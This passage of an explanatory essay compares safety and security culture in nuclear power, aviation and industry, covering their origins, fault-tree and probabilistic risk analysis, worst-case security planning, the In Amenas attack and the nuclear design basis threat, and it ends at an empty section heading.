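# Safety culture and security culture: what aviation, nuclear power and AI developers can learn from each

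## What are safety culture and security culture, and where did they come from?

In industry, safety means preventing accidents, and security means protecting against people who intend harm. Airlines, nuclear power stations and companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need both, but the two developed in separate professions, each with its own training and habits. For example, a safety engineer wants a door in a nuclear plant to open easily because staff may have to escape a fire, while a security officer wants the same door to stay shut because an intruder could use it to steal nuclear material or damage the reactor.

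Safety culture means the shared attitudes and practices by which an organisation gives accident prevention the priority it warrants. Security culture means those by which it guards against people who intend harm. Nuclear experts coined the term "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and modelled "security culture" on it about two decades later.

### Where the line between safety and security runs

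Many languages have one word for both safety and security, such as German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Writers who distinguish the two in English usually do so by intention, treating accidents as safety problems and deliberate acts as security problems. Sissel Jore of the University of Stavanger argues in her chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020) that this is too simple, because workers also break rules on purpose. They leave off protective equipment or take drugs, and safety managers have long had to design for such behaviour, some of which is criminal. Jore reserves the term security for problems that involve malicious intent, where somebody plans to cause harm.

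Suppose a worker on the night shift at a plant switches off an alarm. The plant has a safety problem if he did it because the noise annoyed him, and a security problem if he did it to let an accomplice in. An investigator may not know for some time which it is.

In the same book, Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers draw nearly the same distinction using different definitions. They define safety broadly, as a condition in which negative effects on people's objectives are unlikely, and security as a condition in which *intentional* negative effects are unlikely. This makes security a part of safety. The worker without his goggles still falls outside security, because he intends to save time, not to injure himself. They also point out that a security problem involves at least two parties with conflicting objectives, unlike a safety problem such as a corroded pipe.

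Bieder and Pettersen Gould record a rival definition based on the direction of harm, in which a safe system does not harm its surroundings and a secure system is not harmed by them. Taken literally, this would make an earthquake a security matter, so malicious intent is the more practical test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, draws a similar distinction. According to its *Safety and security culture* page, the purpose of safety is to prevent accidents, and the purpose of security is to prevent intentional acts that might harm a facility or lead to the theft of nuclear material.

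### Four basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. A tank of flammable gas is a hazard even when nothing ignites it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a stretch of fence that no camera covers. Bad luck or error can turn a hazard into a loss, whereas a vulnerability leads to a loss only when somebody decides to exploit it. Paul Schulman notes in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book that any complex system has more ways to fail than to work as its designers meant. An enemy who targets the system's weak points adds to the ways it can fail.

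Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that a single failure or breach does not cause harm. In a typical power reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes and a containment building encloses the vessel. The layers against an intruder might be a fence, a patrol, a locked door and a safe. No number of layers brings the risk to zero. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the protective measures are in place and that someone has decided to accept.

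### From Chernobyl to "safety culture"

In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the IAEA, first used the term "safety culture" in its report on the international meeting held to review the accident. INSAG expanded on the idea in 1988, in a set of basic safety principles for nuclear plants. Other writers took up the term, but nobody had settled what it meant or how an inspector might recognise it.

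INSAG tried to fix this in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), where it conceded that there was still no consensus on the term's meaning. Its definition covers both organisations and individuals. Management has to provide a framework of a written safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough money and trained people. Staff at every level have to respond to it with the right attitude. INSAG considered sound procedures inadequate if people carried them out mechanically.

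INSAG recognised that attitudes are invisible, but argued that they lead to visible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes themselves. It also expected every plant manager to read the description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added an appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves, and insisted that they should not treat it as a yes/no checklist. INSAG assumed that underlying attitudes could be inferred from visible signs, and much of the later argument about measurement is about whether they can.

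### How "nuclear security culture" followed

The concept of security culture predates the attacks of 11 September 2001, though they gave it urgency. In June 2000 a working group discussing whether to revise the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material proposed extracting basic principles from the IAEA's existing recommendations. Security culture became one of those principles. The IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed them in September 2001, and in July 2005 the convention's member states agreed to write them into an amendment. The term thus gained legal standing before anyone had said in detail what it covered. The IAEA's 37-page guide, *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), then explained it.

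The guide's definition of security culture clearly draws on the older definition of safety culture. Both begin with an "assembly of characteristics", and the guide prints the safety definition for comparison.

| | Safety culture (INSAG, 1991) | Nuclear security culture (IAEA, 2008) |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals | Characteristics, attitudes and behaviour of individuals, organisations and institutions |
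| What it is for | Plant safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants | It serves "as a means to support and enhance nuclear security" |
| Main concern | Human error and accidents | Deliberate acts such as theft and sabotage, by outsiders or by staff |
| Handling of information | Open sharing | Only authorised people with a need to know |

Only the safety definition contains a ranking. Elsewhere in the guide, the IAEA gives security a high enough priority to override operational demands, and it leaves senior managers to resolve conflicts between safety and security. The state also plays a larger role in security than in safety. Governments evaluate the threat, decide which information is sensitive and set the rules for judging whether employees are trustworthy. A plant operator can study the wear on its own pumps, but it depends on others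 for intelligence about terrorists.

The two cultures otherwise have much in common. The guide lists a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and open, two-way communication as principles of both, though open communication is in tension with the need-to-know rule. Honest mistakes also matter to both professions, since a guard who forgets to lock a gate helps an intruder. The IAEA's later guidance, *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021), presents security culture as a tool against insiders as well as outsiders.

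### The attack on In Amenas

The concept's best-known test outside the nuclear industry was the attack on the In Amenas gas plant in the Algerian desert, near the Libyan border. On 16 January 2013, 32 heavily armed militants attacked the plant while almost 800 people were on site. Forty people from ten countries died in the four-day siege, which ended when Algerian forces stormed the plant. Five of the dead worked for the Norwegian oil company Statoil (now Equinor), a partner in the joint venture that ran the site. Statoil's board appointed an investigation team led by Torgeir Hagen, a retired general and former head of the Norwegian Intelligence Service. The team conducted 136 interviews.

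According to Statoil's *Publication of the investigation report on the In Amenas terrorist attack* (2013), the investigation concluded that neither Statoil nor the joint venture could have prevented the attack. Yet it also found that the site's own measures could not withstand or even delay an assault on that scale, because everyone relied on the Algerian military to stop attackers further out and nobody had imagined a large armed force reaching the plant. In the terms above, the site had less depth in its defence than it appeared to have. The team made 19 recommendations and called for Statoil to strengthen its security capabilities and culture. Press coverage was harsher. Reuters' *Statoil reveals chronic weak security at Algerian plant before deadly attack* (2013) emphasised warning signs that the company had missed.

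Jore examined how the investigators had used the idea of security culture. In their account, a company with a strong security culture has security leaders with access to top management, enough competence to match the threats it faces, and a security function separate from safety. Statoil lacked much of this. Its staff did not generally see security as everyone's responsibility, and the organisation did not understand security well.

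Jore then assessed the concept of security culture against eight criteria that the political scientist John Gerring proposed for social science concepts. It does well on familiarity and resonance, largely because safety culture already has a good reputation. It does badly on differentiation because most academic writers who describe security culture give it the same attributes as safety culture. The concept also lacks clear indicators, and Jore found a lack of research linking it to organisational performance. Most of the literature concerns information security, which is of limited help to a company worried about armed attacks.

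She also doubts that lessons from safety carry over easily to security. Just culture, the rule that people aren't punished for honest mistakes they report, has no obvious meaning when the person is an attacker. Safety managers teach staff to notice weak signals of trouble, but attackers try not to give any. If vigilance makes staff suspect their colleagues, it may damage the trust that safety reporting depends on.

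Even so, the concept of security culture spread. Half of the Norwegian petroleum companies in a 2015 sample that Jore cites were using it, though it did not seem to change how they organised their security. Companies that rejected it said they could not separate it from safety culture. Jore would still keep the concept, because companies tend to neglect security and the term at least makes it a shared responsibility. She recommends understanding the two cultures separately and managing them together, which differs considerably from the investigators' advice. Her analysis is conceptual and relies mainly on one report, and it does not settle whether a better security culture would have saved anyone at In Amenas.

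### Can anyone measure a culture?

Jore notes that researchers also contest the concept of safety culture, so the newer, related concept of security culture rests on uncertain foundations. There is some evidence that safety culture questionnaires measure something real. *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations* used 120 questions at three stations and reduced the answers to 28 factors, 24 of which correlated with at least one of nine criteria of accident history. With that many comparisons, some correlations will arise by chance, but at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and treating the nine criteria as independent, chance would account for only about ten of the 28. The correlations don't show whether poor attitudes led to accidents or accidents worsened attitudes. The accidents were also presumably everyday ones, such as falls and burns, and survey answers that correlate with those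 may not correlate with the rare accidents that wreck a reactor.

In 2016, after three decades of work on safety culture, the IAEA brought 350 participants from 56 member states to Vienna to review the subject. Asked whether the nuclear sector had defined safety culture clearly, put it into practice adequately and used it appropriately, they collectively had to answer no, according to the IAEA's proceedings, *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*. Several contributors warned against relying too heavily on numbers, since indicators cannot fully capture trust and communication. Staff who fear retribution may also keep quiet, and their silence can look like agreement in a survey. Caroline Pike, who advises national experts at the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that organisations had struggled with several sets of guidelines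 that were similar in intent but different in structure.

*Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024) counts 30 characteristics and 120 indicators in the IAEA's 2008 model of security culture, and the agency has since published a self-assessment method for facilities. The scores are hard to check against real events, because although power stations have minor accidents every year, most sites never face an armed attack. Jore observes that a company with an excellent security culture can still be the target of an attack and suffer badly.

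### Four points of comparison

Practices are easier to observe than attitudes, and safety and security practices differ partly in what people assume causes trouble. Safety engineers treat failures largely as matters of chance and calculate how often combinations of them would lead to an accident, a method known as probabilistic safety assessment. Nuclear guard forces prepare for a design basis threat, the official description of the attackers that an operator must be able to defeat. The two fields also differ in how much residual risk they accept and who has the authority to accept it.

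Organizations learn from security incidents differently than from safety incidents because of the need-to-know rule. An airline benefits when its competitors hear about a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, whereas a detailed account of a near break-in may also help the next intruder. Safety and security also require different tests. An engineer can run a standby pump and record whether it starts, but a plant needs a red team, people who attack it as a real adversary would, to find out whether its guards would stop an intruder.

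## Why do safety engineers estimate probabilities while security engineers assume the worst case?

Safety engineers can estimate probabilities because they have records of how often worn pumps, floods and tired operators cause trouble. There are few records of attacks, and attackers choose when and where to strike after looking at the defences. Security engineers therefore tend to pick a damaging attack and ask whether the site could stop it, regardless of how likely the attack is.

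Nuclear practice follows this division, though not strictly. According to the IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), engineers look for accident risks with deterministic methods (expert judgement and operating experience) and often add probabilistic ones. Security analysis is usually deterministic because probabilistic methods are hard to apply. *Interface between nuclear safety and security* (Berg and Seidel, 2014) also says that safety analysts have numerical frequencies, while security analysts may have only expert opinion.

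### How a fault tree works

A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident. Engineers put the accident, or "top event", at the top and write the events that could cause it below, joined by gates. An OR gate means that any one of the events is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. The engineers continue downwards until they reach basic events, such as a pump failing to start, for which they have failure data.

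The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of teaching slides, uses a fire-protection system as an example. The system fails if it doesn't detect the fire or if no water comes out. Detection fails only if the system misses both the heat and the smoke, so the tree joins those two failures with an AND gate. No water comes out if the pump doesn't start or the nozzles are blocked, so an OR gate joins those.

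Engineers then look for the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that are just enough to cause the top event. If any one event is removed from the set, the rest are not enough to cause it. The fire system has three minimal cut sets: failure of the pump, failure of the nozzles, and failure of both detectors. An engineer with money for one more part should buy a second pump before a third detector, because a pump failure alone can disable the system.

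Analysts estimate the probability of system failure from the list by multiplying the probabilities of the events within each cut set, assuming the events are independent, and adding up the results. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together, but the error is negligible when failures are rare.

A probabilistic safety assessment of a whole plant combines many fault trees. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs in a year. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. The fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a path that ends in an accident gives the frequency of that path. The sum over all such paths is the plant's estimated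 accident frequency.

### Two pumps in one room

Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. Cooling fails only if both pumps fail, which happens once in a million attempts if the failures are independent.

But the pumps probably come from the same manufacturer, and the same crew services them. Suppose that 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of oil, which disables both. The chance of losing both is then:

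0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

This is about 5 in 100,000, or roughly fifty times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. If the plant needs the pumps once every ten years, it would lose cooling on average about once in 200,000 years instead of once in 10 million. A third identical pump would barely help if the bad oil disabled it too, but a pump of a different design would help more.

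Suppose a saboteur gets into the room that holds both pumps. He can disable both, and their failure records don't help predict whether he will succeed. A third pump would help if it were in another building behind another lock, but not if it were in the same room, even with a different design and different oil. The million-to-one figure is correct only if the two pumps fail independently, and the saboteur disables both deliberately because the plant needs one of them to work.

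An attacker could therefore use the safety engineer's list of cut sets to choose targets, and defenders can use it to decide what to protect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to keep vital equipment inside specially protected "vital areas". Sandia National Laboratories' *Vital Area Identification* (2008) describes how to find the smallest set of areas that a plant must protect to prevent every sabotage scenario, taking much of the logic from the plant's existing risk assessment. The IAEA published its own guidance, *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas*, in 2024.

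To model sabotage, analysts replace each component in the fault tree with the room that contains it. If an attacker could cause a meltdown by reaching rooms 1 and 2, or rooms 1 and 3, then guarding room 1 blocks both routes. This analysis doesn't use failure probabilities. A safety analyst may reasonably ignore a combination of four unrelated failures in the same hour, but four saboteurs could cause all of them. Any gaps in the safety model also carry over to the sabotage model.

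### What each side minimises

Let *d* be a choice of defences, *s* something that might go wrong, *p(s)* its probability and *L(d, s)* the loss if it happens with those defences in place. The safety engineer's aim is to minimise expected loss:

choose *d* to minimise the sum over all *s* of *p(s)* × *L(d, s)*

The security engineer's is to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can choose, where *a* is an attack:

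choose *d* to minimise the maximum over all *a* of *L(d, a)*

Under the first rule a terrible event can count for little if it is rare enough. Under the second its rarity is irrelevant.

The two rules can lead to different defences for the same place. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who can attack either city A or city B, but not both. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success in A and a 60 per cent chance in B, and a successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths in either to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so he always chooses the city where he thinks his chances are better.

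If both sides know only these figures, the attacker will choose B and the defender should put all his resources there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, there is a 60 per cent chance that he learns it would and attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A. The table gives the expected deaths under these assumptions.

| Defence | Attacker can't research B | Attacker can research B |
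|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defences is best against the better-informed attacker, although the cities and the defender's knowledge have not changed. A defender following the worst-case rule would split them in both columns, because no attack could then kill more than 200,000 people.

Splitting causes 60,000 more deaths in expectation if the attacker can't do the research, and prevents only 36,000 if he can. A defender who wants to minimise expected deaths and isn't sure which attacker he faces therefore still has to estimate a probability, in this case that the attacker is informed, and should split only if it is above about 62 per cent.

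Brown and Cox recommend a rule between the two, called robust optimisation. The analyst lists every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across those sets. In their example, the probability of an attack on A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on how much the attacker can find out about each city. The rule is the same as the safety engineer's when the analyst is sure of a single set of probabilities, and the same as the security engineer's when she can't rule any out.

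In practice, security engineers also have to limit the attacks they consider. A nuclear plant that prepared for the worst imaginable attack would have to be able to fight off an army, so governments define a design basis threat, which sets the most capable attackers the plant must be prepared for. Deciding which attackers are plausible enough to include is partly a judgement about likelihood.

### Why past attacks predict poorly

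Unlike a pump, an attacker might read the risk assessment and act on it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list may avoid the top two, because the guards will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He picks the third, and the ranking turns out to be wrong because he saw it. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defenders think most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a random one.

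Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem. Some attackers wait until they are almost sure to succeed, while others accept worse odds and attack sooner. If a site has had no attacks for ten years, it may have no enemies, or an attacker may still be waiting for a better chance.

Attack records can also mislead the defender. Brown and Cox invented the following figures to show how. The defender sees only the top row.

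| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks about four times as dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly been using it. The defender, seeing the higher success rate, strengthens the defences against type A. If this pushes the elite attackers towards type B, they will succeed more often.

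This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can mislead safety engineers as well. A good make of pump may have a bad record because plants install it where conditions are harshest. An engineer who discovers this can correct for it, and the correction won't change how the pumps behave. The example shows that a defender can't rule out the paradox from the totals alone, but it doesn't show how often real attack records mislead in this way.

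Past rates are easier to defend when the question concerns a whole country. *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, a post on Schneier's security blog, quotes a passage comparing the risk of dying in a terrorist attack with the risk from home appliances, which kill about 200 Americans a year. According to the passage, deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to border on unacceptable by the usual conventions for risk. This is a reasonable argument against large increases in national spending, but the low rate may partly reflect existing defences, and it doesn't help a plant manager decide which door to guard.

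### The dispute over "threat × vulnerability × consequence"

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security had to decide which places to protect first. It adopted a formula in which risk equals threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) times consequence (the resulting loss). Flood forecasters on the Thames multiplied nearly the same quantities in the nineteenth century.

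Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula could lead governments to spend money in the wrong places. One of his objections was that the three factors depend on one another. Suppose site X is unguarded on half of all days, and an attack always succeeds on those days and always fails on the others. Its average vulnerability is 50 per cent. Site Y is 60 per cent vulnerable every day. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked in a year, the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack on X and 6 per cent on Y. But an attacker who watches X will come when the guards are away, so the chance for X is really 10 per cent, and it should rank above Y.

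An analyst could get the right answer by asking how likely an attack on X is to succeed on the day the attacker chooses, but she would need to know that he has been watching the guards.

Defenders of the formula thought analysts could manage this well enough. Ezell and four colleagues, in the 2010 article that Brown and Cox were answering, called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They held that all probabilities, whether of terrorist attacks or earthquakes, depend on what the analyst currently knows. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), from the US research institute RAND, had made a more practical case. It said that DHS should ideally spend money where it would reduce risk most. Allocating money by estimated risk was "the next best approach" until DHS knew where that was or could set minimum standards for preparedness,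 since places at higher risk probably offer more chances to reduce it.

Ezell and Collins also replied to Brown and Cox in a letter, which Brown and Cox quote in their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the chance of an attack, and that nobody had shown that methods from "simple toy examples" would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

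The letter cited a US military project that aimed to predict international crises with 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with a published evaluation of the project. A naive model could come close to that target by relying mainly on past events, plus facts such as a country's population and whether it had mountains. But a model that used only past events would miss the start and end of every conflict, which governments most want to know.

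Brown and Cox argue convincingly that attackers differ from earthquakes in a way that matters for the calculation, but their claim that better analysis is "easy" is less convincing. Their examples assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal and chances of success, and a real defender may know neither. A counterexample also doesn't show that the formula does worse on average than whatever a busy official would use instead.

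The most detailed independent assessment is the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), for which a committee of scientists examined six of the department's methods. The committee largely agreed with the critics about the arithmetic. It thought breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence was sensible, but that multiplying the three was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Analysts could in principle adjust the factors for their dependence on one another, but they couldn't as easily represent feedback, where a decision that changes one factor alters the others.

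The committee also found that threat estimates depended on which experts were available. In some grant programmes, officials had already halved the weight they gave to threat, from 0.20 to 0.10, so that their priorities would depend less on assumptions about future attacks. By contrast, the committee rated the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art, because they used extensive data and researchers had checked them against real events.

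Game theory is the main alternative. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly. These models account for feedback, but their results depend on what the attacker wants. In the two-city example, the attacker cares only about succeeding. If he wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see that the defender had put everything into B, he would attack A. Expected deaths would then be 300,000, five times what the defender had planned for.

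### Accidents that the estimates missed

Safety engineers' estimates also depend on how complete their lists of what can go wrong are. The National Research Council's committee noted that rivers often have only 50 to 100 years of flow records, so estimates of a once-in-1,000-year flood are very uncertain. Even mature risk assessments of industrial and natural hazards are commonly uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, some of the flood defences collapsed with the water below the level they were designed to withstand, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers had thought.

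Feedback also occurs with risks other than terrorism. Better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood does get through. Even though floods involve no adversary, an estimate of flood damage will be too low if it ignores how people respond to the levee.

The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 resembled the example of the two pumps. An earthquake cut off outside power to the plant, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. According to Berg and Seidel, probabilistic assessments before the accident did not consider combinations of events that each exceeded what designers had planned for, such as an earthquake and a tsunami. Security analysts have to assume that an attacker may do several things at once. Someone who had asked what would happen if a saboteur disabled all the generators might have found the weakness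 without estimating how high a tsunami could be.

Worst-case analysis has the same limitation, however, because somebody has to think of the case, and at In Amenas nobody had.

Engineers sometimes know about a problem but misjudge it. In March 2002, a cavity was found in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Boric acid had leaked from cracked nozzles and eaten through to a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick, which was never meant to hold the reactor's pressure. Admiral James Ellis told the National Academy of Sciences' *Brazil-U.S. Workshop on Strengthening the Culture of Nuclear Safety and Security* (2015) that the US industry had thought it understood this kind of corrosion and considered it unimportant. Stephanie Morrow of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the same workshop that the plant had put production ahead of safety. Such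 a priority is hard to represent in a fault tree as a basic event with a failure rate.

Software design errors are the hardest case for traditional methods. A pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, but software follows its code exactly, even in situations its programmers failed to foresee. Two computers running the same faulty program will both go wrong in such a situation. The share of failures with a common cause is close to 100 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the pump example, so the second computer adds almost no protection against that error.

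At the workshop, Ricardo Moraes of the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer described one response, a method called System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). The engineer who developed it, Nancy Leveson, also argues that intent hardly matters to the analysis. STAMP treats accidents as the result of interactions between machines, software, people and organisations, so it can find dangerous combinations in which no part has failed. Moraes called the early results promising, but Embraer had only just begun to evaluate the method. It had tried STAMP on some very simple cases, including landing gear, but not yet on fly-by-wire controls, in which the pilot controls the aircraft through software.

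## How much remaining risk does each side accept, and who sets the limit?

Safety regulators usually state the remaining risk they accept as a probability, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Security regulators instead describe an attacker the operator must be able to defeat. The operator has no duty to defeat stronger adversaries, and nobody publishes the probability that one will attack. Governments set both kinds of limit, but in security they also take responsibility for attacks by stronger adversaries.

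### One failure in a billion flight hours

The worse the result of a failure would be, the less likely aircraft designers have to make it. They call the result a failure condition, such as losing all control of the rudder, whichever parts caused it. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill people on board, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

To put a number on this, regulators started from the accident record. *AMJ 25.1309*, advisory material that accompanied Europe's design rules for large aircraft, put the risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe causes at about one per million flight hours. Problems with the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10 per cent of that. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, sets out the next steps. New aircraft should do no worse, so all their systems together may cause one serious accident in ten million hours. But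 nobody could tell whether a design met that target until engineers had analysed every system on board. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000,000 per hour, for all systems

1 in 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour, for each failure condition

According to Sassofia's notes, regulators chose the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". If a design had 300 such conditions exactly at the limit, each would comply, but the aircraft would be three times as dangerous as intended. The target also leaves out the other 90 per cent of serious accidents.

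Manufacturers cannot test for an event this rare, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers rely on calculation instead, and the FAA circular *AC 25.1309-1B* covers how to work out an average probability per flight hour. These calculations can go wrong in the same way as the two-pump estimate, if failures that look independent share a cause. The design rules therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

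According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. The figure's derivation doesn't clearly fit these aircraft, because they have no long accident record and there is no particular reason to think they have 100 catastrophic failure conditions. AI developers who set risk thresholds have a similar problem, since they have no record of past catastrophes from which to derive them.

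### Nuclear safety goals and the British test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in 1986 by comparing reactors with the other dangers people face. The first goal, as restated in an NRC staff paper, is that an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The second, given in the NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, is that the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

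If accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people each year and cancer kills 20, the plant may add a yearly risk of up to 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 20 in 10 million for death from cancer.

Deaths outside the plant site are hard to calculate because they depend on wind, evacuation and many other factors. Engineers therefore also use a benchmark of one core damage event per reactor in 10,000 years of operation. If 100 reactors all just met that benchmark, there would be about one such event per century among them.

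The status of that benchmark was disputed for some time. In 1998, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that core damage frequency become a fundamental goal. The agency's staff later proposed a safety goal of preventing core damage, stated without a number, as NRC (2000) records. The commissioners rejected the proposal and told staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. A plant whose assessment shows two core damage events in 10,000 years has therefore missed a benchmark but hasn't broken the law. The binding requirements in its licence cover equipment, testing and operating conditions. This may change, because a reactor licensing proposal that was open for comment until 31 August 2026 includes "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for safety assessments, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule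 at virtual Q&A*.

British law puts less weight on a target number. An employer must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) added upper and lower limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is normally intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

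Suppose a guard rail would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a death for 20 years. On average, that prevents 1/500 of a death, which is worth £4,000 if society values preventing one death at £2 million. An employer would have to fit the rail if it cost £4,000, and probably if it cost £8,000, but could refuse if it cost £100,000. Under the American goals, an engineer who has reached the target can argue for stopping there, but the British test requires her to continue as long as worthwhile improvements remain.

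The IAEA applies a version of the British idea to security too. Its 2010 report on the interface between safety and security says that radiation risks, including those from malicious acts, must be as low as reasonably achievable, taking social and economic factors into account. However, the guard-rail calculation needs a probability, and one is rarely available for an attack.

### How the design basis threat works

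The design basis threat has been in the NRC's regulations since 1979. The current public version, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, requires the operator to prepare for attackers who may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have military training, know which equipment to destroy and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they may arrive by land or water. An insider may help them passively, by passing on information, or actively, by disabling alarms and joining in the fighting. The operator must also prepare for vehicle bombs on land and water, a threat from its own staff acting alone and a cyber attack.

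The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs, because an attacker who knew the number could bring enough people to outnumber the guards. Some supporting guidance is secret for the same reason. For example, NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* refers to a non-public guide on planning for attacks. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the limit is high enough.

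The numbers for earlier periods have leaked out. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the American design basis threat of the 1990s was a single team of three people, with one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault. It had hardly changed since the 1970s, when the usual view was that the authorities would detect any larger conspiracy. The public version from that time, reproduced by the online law library Chanrobles, gave the number only as "several persons".

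On 11 September 2001 nineteen hijackers attacked in four teams, and none expected to survive. The NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat in April 2003, and its later final rule, *Design Basis Threat*, made similar requirements general. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revision added attacks by water and over the internet, but not from the air. Plants do not have to be able to stop an airliner, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) says a 2009 rule required reactor operators to establish procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for limiting fires.

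In the United States, the NRC defines the design basis threat. The IAEA says an operator may be responsible only for protecting against threats up to the design basis threat, and that the state must then be ready to reinforce the guards and, if necessary, retake the plant. The guards' job against a stronger force is to delay it until help arrives. Under a separate American rule, operators need not defend against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person.

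The regulation thus limits what the operator has to do without stating how much risk is left. Let *a* be the expected number of attacks a year that fit the description, and *e* the share of them that the guards defeat. Let *b* be the yearly number of stronger attacks, and *q* the share of those that succeed. Then:

successful attacks per year = *a*(1 − *e*) + *bq*

The regulation is about *e*, which mock assaults test. It gives no value for *a*, *b* or *q*.

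In an invented example, attacks of the expected kind come once every 1,000 years and the guards defeat 95 per cent of them, which leaves 5 successful attacks in 100,000 years. Stronger attacks come once every 10,000 years and succeed 80 per cent of the time, which adds 8 more. Most of the risk then comes from attackers whom the operator has no duty to defeat, and better guards would reduce that part of the risk only if they also delayed the stronger force.

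### Is the acceptable risk the same for accidents and attacks?

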